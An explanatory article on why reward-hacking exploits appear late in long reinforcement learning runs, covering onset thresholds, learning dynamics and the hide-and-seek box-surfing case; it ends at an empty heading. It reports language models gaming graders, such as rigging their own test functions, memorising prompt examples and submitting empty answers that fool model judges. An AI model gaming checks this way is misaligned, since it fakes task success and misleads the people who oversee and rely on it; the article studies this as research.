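# When Exploits Appear in Long Reinforcement Learning Runs

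## What is an environment exploit, and what makes one late?

An environment exploit is a way of gaining reward that the designers did not intend, using a flaw in a simulator, game, test or scoring rule. Exploits occur in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward for what it does, and in evolutionary computation, where programs improve through repeated copying, variation and selection. They are a kind of reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

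All such behaviour stems from a mismatch between what developers want and what training optimises. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the first the true objective and the second the proxy reward. Developers use a proxy because they can seldom measure the true objective itself. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program), which stands in for working code.

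Some exploits appear almost at once, while others follow a long stretch of ordinary progress. The best-known late exploit is "box surfing", which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, saw only after 380 million simulated games of hide-and-seek. A developer who watched only the first half of that run would have seen no sign of it.

### How the two kinds of training work

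For example, a simulated cart might be trained to reach the exit of a small maze. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose moves, is a table that gives the probability of going up, down, left or right from each cell. An episode is one complete attempt, which starts at the entrance and ends when the cart reaches the exit or has made 100 moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. At the start of training, all four moves are equally likely, so the cart wanders.

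The training algorithm runs a batch of episodes and compares their rewards. Suppose one episode in a batch of four reaches the exit. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful episode stands 0.75 above the average and the other three stand 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes the moves of the successful episode slightly more probable and the moves of the others slightly less. That adjustment is one update, and in its simplest form the rule is

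θ_new = θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − m) · ∇ log π(τᵢ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, η for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), N for the number of episodes in the batch, Rᵢ for the reward of episode i, m for the batch average, and π(τᵢ) for the probability that the policy gave to the moves of that episode. If all four episodes score 0, every difference is zero and the policy stays as it was. The same holds for an exploit: until some episode contains it, the update has nothing to reinforce.

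Larger systems have the same structure. In hide-and-seek, the policy was a neural network, and an episode lasted 240 time steps. At each step, the seekers received +1 if they could see a hider and −1 if all hiders were out of sight, and the hiders received the opposite. When a language model is trained, the model is the policy, and an episode, usually called a rollout, is one complete answer to a prompt. A test program or a second model then scores the answer.

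Instead of using such an update rule, an evolutionary algorithm would keep a population of, say, 100 carts for the maze, each with its own table of moves. Each cart runs the maze, and a fitness function, the counterpart of the reward, scores the result. The algorithm drops the low scorers, copies the high scorers and makes small random changes to the copies. One such round is called a generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) names the three ingredients as replication, variation and selection, and gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. Selection acts on the whole table at once, so a lucky change spreads along with the rest of that cart's table. In both methods, the designer's goal affects the search only through the score.

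### A faulty world or a faulty score

Suppose a bug in the maze program lets the cart pass through a wall by pushing twice into a certain corner. The scoring rule is sound, since the cart really does reach the exit, but the simulation allows a move that it should not. Now suppose the simulation works as designed, but the scoring rule rewards the wrong behavior. To speed up learning, the designer has added 0.1 points each time the cart enters a marked cell halfway through the maze. A cart that moves in and out of that cell for 100 moves collects nearly 5 points, while one that passes through it once and finishes the maze gets 1.1.

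Both kinds have well-known real examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a flaw in the simulator. It also describes a boat in the game CoastRunners that circled to hit the same bonus targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In another of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Lehman and colleagues make a similar distinction among their anecdotes from digital evolution, with one group for badly specified fitness functions and another for cases in which evolution exposed unknown bugs.

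Krakovna and colleagues count both kinds as specification errors because, in their view, a designer who trusts a faulty simulator has made a wrong assumption about the task, just as a designer who writes a faulty reward has. That is a fair way to assign responsibility, but the two kinds can differ in how easy they are to spot, which matters when dating them. A cart passing through a wall is visible on video, while a cart shuttling across a marked cell makes only legal moves, so an observer has to compare its score with the intended result to notice the exploit.

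Many real cases mix the two. Box surfing relies on odd physics, since an agent could push itself along even with its feet off the ground, but this followed from how the designers had defined movement. The distinction is even less clear in programming tasks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used one training environment in which a language model could write its own version of the function that tested its code, and the grader would run the model's version. The test function is both part of the world in which the program runs and the source of the score. In the paper's other environment, the grader accepted code that passed only the examples printed in the prompt, so a model could memorise those answers, which is much closer to a pure scoring fault.

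### Late by which clock?

Researchers measure when events happen in training by counting episodes, frames (single time steps of a simulation), update steps, generations or hours, and the unit they choose affects which events look late. Baker and colleagues report that hiders took 132.3 million episodes, equivalent to 31.7 billion frames or 34 hours, to learn to lock away the ramps that seekers used to climb into the hiders' shelters.

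Update steps are the least portable of these units, because the amount of experience in a step depends on the batch size. The runs behind *SimHack* used 256 rollouts per update by default, and between 128 and 1,024 in variations. Suppose that an exploit becomes common once a model has produced 51,200 rollouts:

| Rollouts per update | Update step of the event | Rollouts up to the event |
|---|---|---|
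| 128 | 400 | 51,200 |
| 256 | 200 | 51,200 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 51,200 |

The exploit appears after one-eighth as many update steps in the last row as in the first, but after the same number of rollouts in all three. Population size has the same effect in evolution. Running 5,000 fitness tests takes 50 generations with a population of 100, but 5 with a population of 1,000.

The table assumes that only the total number of attempts matters. This is a simplification, because the policy changes only at updates, and larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of attempts. The hide-and-seek experiments suggest that the assumption can hold over a limited range. When Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, runs with larger batches reached ramp defence in fewer updates and fewer hours, but the number of episodes needed changed only slightly for batches of at least 32,000 chunks, each ten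 time steps long. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 chunks never converged.

Lateness also depends on the length of the run. Step 90 is near the end of a 100-step run but near the beginning of a 3,000-step run, and published work on language models includes runs of both lengths. Readers therefore need the batch size and planned length to judge whether an exploit at step 90 appeared late.

### Discovery, amplification and onset

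An exploit can be late because discovery takes a long time, because amplification is slow, or both. Discovery is the first time the policy carries out the exploit in an episode and earns reward for it. Amplification is the later growth in the exploit's frequency as training reinforces it. Onset is when that frequency passes a stated threshold, so the time to onset includes the wait for discovery and part of the amplification.

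An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that onset can come long after discovery. The company, which sells reinforcement learning services, gave a small language model a hidden bonus for using a particular word in its stories. For the word "Tuesday", the baseline rate, meaning the fraction of attempts that contained it before training, was 0.16%. With 128 rollouts per step, the word should appear about once every five steps, yet its frequency had reached only 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect attributes the long wait for rare words to an early "search" phase, but at that baseline rate the model probably produced its first rewarded "Tuesday" within the first few steps, and most of the delay was slow amplification. A researcher who defined onset as the word appearing in half of all rollouts would have recorded no onset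 in this run.

There is no agreed threshold. Three studies from 2026 each chose a different rule.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step t at which the hacking rate H(t), the share of sampled rollouts that exploit the loophole, reaches a threshold τ, which they set at 0.5. If a run never reaches the threshold, they record its last step as the onset, which may be earlier than the true onset.

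*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) sets the threshold at 25% and requires the rate to stay there for two evaluations in a row, which guards against a single outlier. It also counts exploits differently from *SimHack*, so applying the same percentage to the same run could give different dates. Beigi, Jin and Huang count a rollout in their programming tasks only if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests used for training and below 0.1 on a complete set of tests. In *SimHack*'s test-writing environment, a failed attempt to cheat can also count, as can a correct solution that comes with a rigged test function.

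The third rule requires two signs at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment, CHERRL, in which one language model grades another and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They track the average gap between the reward with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. Onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they try twelve pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15, 20, 25 and 30%, and take the most frequent onset step. The twelve results fell between steps 91 and 95 in one run and between steps 301 and 443 in another. Since each answer earns either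 the whole bonus or none of it, an average gap of 0.10 means that about one answer in five has earned it. The CHERRL rule therefore detects onset at roughly the same level of exploitation as the 25% rule, well before half of the rollouts show the exploit.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a model produces 256 rollouts per step, and the first exploit occurs in one rollout at step 40. From then on, the odds of the exploit (the number of rollouts with it divided by the number without) double every 20 steps. To apply the 25% rule, an experimenter evaluates the model every ten steps. The table includes a 2% threshold, which a team that wanted an early alarm might choose.

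| Event | Update step | Rollouts so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 40 | 10,240 |
| Rate passes 2% | 88 | 22,528 |
| Rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row | 170 | 43,520 |
| At least half of rollouts | 200 | 51,200 |

The rules of Beigi and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues place the onset 30 steps apart here, and the early alarm comes 82 steps before the earlier of the two. If the run had stopped at step 150, with the exploit in about 15% of rollouts, neither published rule would have given an onset. The low threshold is sensitive to noise, because 2% of 256 rollouts is about five, and chance alone can move a count of that size by two or three from one step to the next.

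### Longer or wider

Optimisation strength is how hard a training process pushes towards high proxy reward. Its components include the learning rate and the quality of the algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. Two other components, training duration and search breadth, are easy to vary and count. Training duration is how long optimisation runs, measured in episodes, updates, generations or frames. Search breadth is how many attempts a process makes in parallel for each update, and how varied those attempts are.

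Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, treat duration and breadth as separate ways of scaling up reinforcement learning for language models. They took a model whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and continued its training with 512, after which its mathematics scores rose again. Their subject was legitimate performance, but the formula they use for finding a correct answer applies equally to finding an exploit. If each attempt has an independent probability p of containing it, the chance of at least one occurrence in k attempts is

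1 − (1 − p)^k

An exploit with p = 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. The chance is the same whether the 512 attempts come in one wide update or in 32 successive updates of 16, as long as p doesn't change.

In practice, p changes because training changes the policy. Training may teach a prerequisite skill, one the exploit requires, and so raise p from practically zero. It may also lower p by settling the policy into a habit that leads away from the exploit. Widening a run adds attempts at the policy's current skill level, while lengthening it adds attempts and also changes the policy. So for any particular flaw, it is an open question whether lengthening or widening a run will reveal an exploit that a shorter run would not have shown.

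## Why can an exploit stay unused for most of a run?

An exploit cannot spread until some attempt contains it, and then spreads only as fast as the training algorithm reinforces it. Simple formulas describe both delays if the exploit's probability and reward stay fixed. In real runs they often change, and such a change can end the delay. Examples that begin with "suppose" use invented numbers.

### The wait for discovery

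Suppose an exploit has a probability p of one in a million in each episode, and training does not alter it. As with parallel attempts, the chance that at least one of n episodes contains the exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

which comes to 63% after one million episodes and 95% after three million. The average wait is 1/p, or one million episodes, but individual runs vary enormously. One run in twenty would find the exploit within about 51,000 episodes, and another one in twenty would still be waiting after three million. Past failures do not bring the discovery any closer, so after two million empty episodes the expected remaining wait is still one million. A single late discovery is therefore weak evidence of how rare an exploit is. Repeated runs with different random seeds are much better evidence.

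The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of an exploit that nobody has seen. If an auditor checks n episodes and finds no exploit, the largest p still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists use this limit for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

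An audit that finds no exploit in 3,000 episodes thus puts the rate below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, about 100 of the 102,400 rollouts in a run of 400 updates with 256 rollouts each would still contain the exploit. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in deployed models, which may behave well in a small test and still fail among billions of requests. They estimate each request's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

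Both methods assume that the model stays the same, but every training update changes the policy slightly. The 3/n limit applies to the policy that the auditor sampled and can be badly wrong for the policy 50 updates later.

### Why an empty batch gives no push

A softmax policy gives each behaviour an adjustable score, called a logit, and picks each behaviour with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. When no episode in a batch contains the exploit, the update rule for the maze cart leaves the exploit's logit unchanged, because the rule subtracts the batch average, which makes the positive and negative terms cancel for any absent behaviour. The exploit's probability can still fall, since an honest strategy whose logit is rising takes a larger share.

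Many experiments with language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer only with the others in its group. If p, the chance that an answer contains the exploit, is 0.1% and each group has 16 answers, about 98% of groups contain no exploit, and neither do 77% of batches of 16 groups. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when every answer in a group fails, the rewards are identical and the group contributes nothing to training. The paper adds hints to hard problems, which makes a group more likely to contain a success if the hints raise each answer's chance of succeeding. A prompt that happened to hint at a loophole would make an exploit likely to appear sooner in the same way.

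Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor an engineer can produce one, however sophisticated the algorithm. Likewise, no algorithm can reinforce an exploit that the model has zero probability of producing.

Unlike a table of logits, a neural network uses the same parameters for many prompts. Deng and colleagues therefore include a term in their simulator of coding runs for how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt raises its probability on others. Through this effect, one chance discovery can make the exploit more likely on prompts where it has never occurred.

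The first update toward an exploit is also unreliable. When only one answer in a group earns reward, the part of the GRPO update that comes from successes depends entirely on that answer, including anything incidental in it. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes in the group. A model may therefore need to find an exploit several separate times before the exploit starts to become steadily more common.

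### How fast a discovered exploit spreads

Suppose a policy has only two behaviours, an ordinary one and an exploit whose reward is higher by D. Let p be the exploit's current probability and p₀ its starting value. A behaviour's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, so the exploit's advantage is (1 − p)D and the ordinary behaviour's is −pD.

A real model has far more than two behaviours, but training can affect it in much the same way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy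 on the same questions with label B dropped from 40% to zero. The training had mainly changed how often each existing behaviour appeared.

How long the takeover lasts depends on the update.

**Plain policy gradient.** Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, start from the result that, on average, each logit changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage. The exploit's logit therefore rises at the rate p(1 − p)D, and the ordinary behaviour's logit falls at the same rate. Converting the growing gap between the logits into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), so

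dp/dt = 2D · p²(1 − p)²

A rare exploit becomes more common slowly at first because the policy seldom samples it and because a given rise in its logit adds little to its probability. While p is small, the equation implies that 1/p falls at a steady rate of about 2D. Since 1/p starts at 1/p₀, the exploit takes over after a time of about 1/(2D·p₀).

**Reward divided by its standard deviation.** GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the two-behaviour model, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), and the equation becomes

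dp/dt = 2 · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Now 1/√p falls at a steady rate of about 1, so the takeover takes a time of about 1/√p₀. This time does not depend on D, so a tiny bonus spreads as fast as a large one if nothing else makes the rewards differ. Davis and Recht reach the same equation by showing that GRPO, in an idealised form with large groups, performs gradient ascent on arcsin √p instead of p. Near zero, arcsin √p is much steeper than p.

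**Natural gradient or replicator dynamics.** The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For two behaviours it reads

dp/dt = D · p(1 − p)

The log-odds rise at a constant rate D, so the takeover takes about ln(1/p₀)/D. Natural gradient methods, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's choices instead of its parameters, give the same equation in this model. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation with plain softmax policy gradient and explains that policy gradient is slower because its updates contain an extra factor of the action's probability.

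The table gives the time until half of all attempts contain the exploit, calculated from the full equations with a learning rate of 1. The last column is the important one. Times in different rows are not comparable, because a learning rate of 1 means something different for each method.

| Update | Approximate law | Time from p₀ = 1% | Time from p₀ = 0.1% | How many times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
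| Plain policy gradient | 1/(2D·p₀) | 54/D | 506/D | 9.4 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 1/√p₀ | 9.8 | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| Natural gradient or replicator | ln(1/p₀)/D | 4.6/D | 6.9/D | 1.5 |

Under plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1% spends nearly nine-tenths of the takeover time below 1%. Its frequency looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, even though neither the exploit nor the task has changed. Under the replicator equation, the exploit spends only a third of the time below 1%. Selection in an evolving population resembles the replicator case, so a beneficial mutation should multiply from the start if it survives its first few generations.

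Theory and experiment give some support for the slowest law, 1/p₀. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that gradient ascent on a softmax policy can stay far below the best score for a number of steps proportional to the number of available actions, K. If all actions are equally likely at the start, each has probability p₀ = 1/K, so the number of steps scales as 1/p₀. This is a worst-case result, and typical problems may take fewer steps.

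Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They planted 14 kinds of empty answer in the model's fine-tuning data at rates between 0.3% and 4%. They then calculated each kind's exposure, which is the rate at which the model produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. They counted an exploit as established once it had risen by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. In the 12 main runs where this happened, the first exploit to become established was always the one with the highest exposure, and the time it took was close to inversely proportional to its exposure.

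This is surprising because the runs used GRPO, for which the two-behaviour model predicts a square-root law. The likely explanation is that the exploit was not the only source of reward. On hard problems, the judges that the model could fool accepted about 20% of its answers from the beginning, so the standard deviation that GRPO divides by was already about 0.4, and a rare exploit hardly changed it. Dividing by a near-constant changes the speed of learning but not the form of the law, so the 1/p₀ law returns. Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler account in which an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples, though the number ranged from 234 to 804. Prime Intellect's keyword runs fit less well, because they look closer to the logarithmic law for words with a baseline rate above about 1%. The three laws are best used as a guide to how much a lower starting rate might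 matter, and real networks may fall between them.

The logarithmic law also describes an average over many samples. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the replicator-style update has to weight each sampled action by one over its probability. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% therefore gets a weight of 1,000 when it is sampled and contributes nothing otherwise. The behaviour grows faster on average, but with much more noise, and it still cannot start growing until it is first sampled.

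### When training changes the odds

Suppose an agent in a game can pass through a wall only in one distant room. It reaches the room in one episode out of 1,000, and once there it makes the right move one time in 1,000, which gives the same one-in-a-million probability as before. If ordinary training then teaches the agent to visit the room in every episode, p rises to one in 1,000, even though the agent is no more likely to make the move once there. The expected wait falls from a million episodes to a thousand.

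When p changes from episode to episode, the chance of discovery becomes

1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

Suppose the agent learns the route at episode 100,000. It has just under a 10% chance of having found the exploit by then, but a 95% chance of finding it within the next 3,000 episodes. In most runs, the agent would find the exploit soon after learning this prerequisite skill. An audit that found no use of the exploit in the first 100,000 episodes would have put the rate below 0.003% per episode, but the true rate would be more than 30 times that limit once the agent learned the route.

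Amplification speeds up for the same reason. In a task with many situations, the gradient for an action is the product of how often the policy reaches the situation, how likely it is to take the action there, and the action's advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives this general form. A policy that rarely reaches the room barely reinforces the trick, even when the trick's advantage is large.

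Whether an agent learns the skill gradually or suddenly depends on how far it is beyond what the agent can already do. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that must carry out a chain of steps and earns reward only for the final result. Beyond a critical chain length, the gradient at the start of training is almost zero. If the training mix contains chains of gradually increasing length, progress on each length makes the next one learnable, and the reward rises smoothly. If the next length is much greater, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Experiments on multiplying numbers showed the same pattern, and when the mix skipped many digit lengths, performance on the longer problems sometimes never improved. The paper did not study exploits,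 but an exploit that requires a long sequence of precise steps should face the same obstacle.

An exploit can also become more likely because it happens to appear in good answers. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues measured how often each planted feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. The policy was slower to start exploiting features that tended to occur in unsuccessful answers. They attribute this to training reinforcing whatever a good answer contains, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common even before the policy starts exploiting it.

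### When a useless trick begins to pay

In the equations above, D was positive from the start. In competitive games, D depends on what the opponent does and can change sign. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers lost their usual way over the walls once the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, and this changed the value of everything else the seekers could try.

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the effect with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads in the first 40% of rounds and tails in the rest. In a 100-round game, tails therefore loses for 40 rounds before it starts to win. Even Hedge, a fast method that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps, needs time to recover. Heads gains a lead of two points per round for 40 rounds and then loses it at the same rate, so tails catches up only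 around round 80. Plain policy gradient did considerably worse than Hedge once the researchers added a third action that always lost. Its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant.

An exploit can stay rare for a while after it becomes the best option, because training lowered its probability while it earned less reward than the alternatives. The longer that earlier period lasted, the more its probability has to recover. If the probability fell so low that no batch contains the exploit, the policy must also sample it again before training can reinforce it.

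### Competition from honest work

An exploit's value also depends on the alternatives. Some exploits, such as rigging a unit test, replace honest work. If the exploit earns full marks with probability f and an honest attempt does so with probability q, then D = f − q, and D shrinks as the policy gets better at the task. Lyu and colleagues saw this in a run where they had blocked the leading exploit. They expected a fake system message to take its place, but the judge accepted that message on only 30% of problems, when it was already accepting 26% of the model's answers overall. The message gained almost nothing over the average and never spread.

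Problem difficulty had a larger effect. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs, with one run in each pair training on hard problems and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. GRPO gives each success more weight when few answers in a group succeed, and an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

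The order of problems can therefore affect when an exploit appears. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy programming problems first made the exploit appear earlier than many other orderings did. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, and that these problems yield few correct solutions to compete with the exploit.

If honest work succeeds every time, an exploit that replaces it can at best earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when plain policy gradient adjusts a mixture of fixed behaviours and two of them tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing more common relative to the other. A rare exploit that earns the same reward as a reliable honest solution should therefore become even rarer relative to it.

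Other exploits add to honest work instead of replacing it, as with a hidden bonus for using a certain word. Honest work doesn't reduce the value of such a bonus, but variation in honest scores can weaken the push towards it. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and 1% of rollouts earn it. If all rollouts receive the same honest score, the bonus is the only source of variation, and its advantage after dividing by the standard deviation is about 10. If honest scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, that advantage drops to about 0.33. Prime Intellect describes this as competing gradients. In its experiments, the model had more difficulty learning the bonus while it was still improving on the main task than when that task was already perfect or practically impossible. An honest score that stalls halfway should be an intermediate case, because scores there still vary by chance.

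This explains why only some exploits can earn more reward than an honest strategy that has stopped improving. If the model already gets full marks on a task, an exploit that adds a bonus can earn more, but a shortcut to the same marks can't. If the model can't do the task, either kind of exploit can earn more.

A nearly perfect honest strategy can also delay a slightly better exploit for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) introduced an example, which Mei and Osband revisit, that has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. These can represent an exploit, an honest solution and a useless behaviour that takes up 94% of attempts at the start. If the exploit starts at 5% and the honest solution at 1%, the policy comes close to the best score within 100 iterations. With these two starting shares swapped, it needs more than 7,000.

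If the honest solution starts at 5%, its logit grows more than four times as fast as the exploit's in the first update, and the honest solution soon makes up most of the attempts. From then on the exploit is rare and only 0.1 better than average, so its logit barely changes. The probability of the best action can even fall at first. In a multi-step problem built to show this, *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that the logit of the best action keeps dropping through a long early stage.

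Mei and Osband analyse an update from Osband's earlier work that gives much less weight to rare actions with below-average results. In its simplest form, the time it takes to leave a poor strategy grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio between that strategy and the best one. A better training algorithm could therefore make an exploit appear earlier, even if the flaw stays the same.

One exploit can also delay another. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two kinds of empty answer. The kind that the judge accepted less often took hold first because the model produced it more often. In three of these runs, the kind accepted more often took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. In the fourth, the model had already stopped producing the kind accepted more often, and the first exploit remained.

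### Five reasons for lateness

These mechanisms give four reasons why an exploit might start late. A fifth possibility is that it only seems to start late. The table lists the evidence that would point to each.

| Reason | What causes the delay | Evidence in the records of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The exploit would pay from the start, but the policy hardly ever tries it | No early examples, and very different discovery times in repeated runs |
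| Needs a prerequisite | The policy cannot yet carry it out | Discovery soon after a particular skill appears, in run after run |
| Not yet worthwhile | Other behaviour earns as much or more | Early examples with no reward advantage, then growth after the opponent, task or honest score changes |
| Slow to amplify | Each update adds little to its frequency | Rewarded examples long before onset, with a gradual rise |
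| Present but unnoticed | Nobody looked for it, or the check missed it | Examples in old logs or recordings from before the first report |

The 3/n limit assumes that the auditor recognises every exploit. If a check catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s·n). If it catches one in ten, 3,000 apparently clean episodes rule out only rates above 1%, whereas a perfect check would rule out rates above 0.1%. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the trial followed and for how long. Wang and colleagues observe that when language models are graded by other models, reward hacking often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong.

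More than one reason can apply to the same exploit. The policy may at first lack a skill the exploit requires, then take time to try the exploit by chance, and then use it more often only gradually. A single reported date usually marks when someone noticed the behaviour, so it cannot be used to separate these stages. Researchers would need records of the first rewarded example and of the exploit's frequency afterwards, or new runs that start from a saved copy of the policy.

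The cause of a delay also determines whether more attempts per update would shorten it. If an exploit is only rare, ten times as many attempts should cut the expected number of updates before discovery by a factor of about ten. If it needs a skill the policy lacks, the same increase achieves very little because the probability of success is close to zero. More attempts also do not raise the reward of an exploit that earns too little to be reinforced. If an exploit is slow to amplify, more attempts make the updates less noisy but do not change the average growth per update in the three laws.

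## Why did box surfing appear only after 380 million games of hide-and-seek?

In box surfing, a seeker climbs onto a loose box, holds on to it and rides it to the hiders' shelter. Seekers had little to gain from this until the hiders began to lock the ramps away, and they couldn't do it until they had learned to climb a ramp. Meeting both conditions took roughly the first third of the 380 million games. The seekers then played some 250 million more before they surfed, and the published results don't show why.

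### The rules of the game

Baker and colleagues ran the game in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and, in the standard version, a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. The agents were spheres. At each time step, an agent could push itself along, turn, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so a ramp that the hiders locked stayed in place until they unlocked it.

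Each 240-step episode began with a preparation phase of 96 steps (40%), in which the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents received no direct reward for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

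The agents trained by self-play. A single neural network controlled both sides, with each agent acting on its own observations, so each team faced opponents of about its own level. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that discourages large changes. It maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where A is an action's advantage, r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Once r passes 1.2 for a good action, raising it further gains nothing, so a single lucky episode has a limited effect on the policy. Baker and colleagues trained the agents three times, with different random seeds.

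### Six stages and a long quiet interval

When one team finds a winning strategy, the other team faces a new problem, and its solution creates the next one. Baker and colleagues call this sequence an autocurriculum, a term from earlier work by Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind. It can also arise without two opposing teams. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* describes it in a 2026 self-play experiment with simulated traffic, where some drivers took different paths as they improved, which created new conflicts for others.

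Hide-and-seek went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
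| 5. Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to get onto a box, then ride it | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their fort | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues give no figure for the last stage. The 458 million figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that box surfing appeared at almost 390 million games, slightly later than 380 million.

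The date of ramp defence is less certain than the table suggests. In the batch-size experiment, the default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach it, about 22 million more than the stage-by-stage account implies. Baker and colleagues do not explain the difference. The stage-by-stage figures are approximate, and a stricter test of when a stage had begun would also give a later date.

The quiet interval before surfing therefore lasted either 270 million or 248 million episodes, which is 71% or 65% of the games played by then. The default model reached ramp defence in 34 hours, and at that speed the interval would have lasted 64 to 69 hours, or nearly three days. At the same speed, 458 million episodes would have taken about 118 hours, which fits lead researcher Bowen Baker's statement to Inverse that the games finished within five days.

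The researchers had expected ramp defence, the fourth stage, to be the last, because it seemed to remove the seekers' only tool. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged. Although the researchers had been wrong about the fourth stage, they say in the paper that the game probably has no stages beyond the sixth.

### How a seeker rides a box

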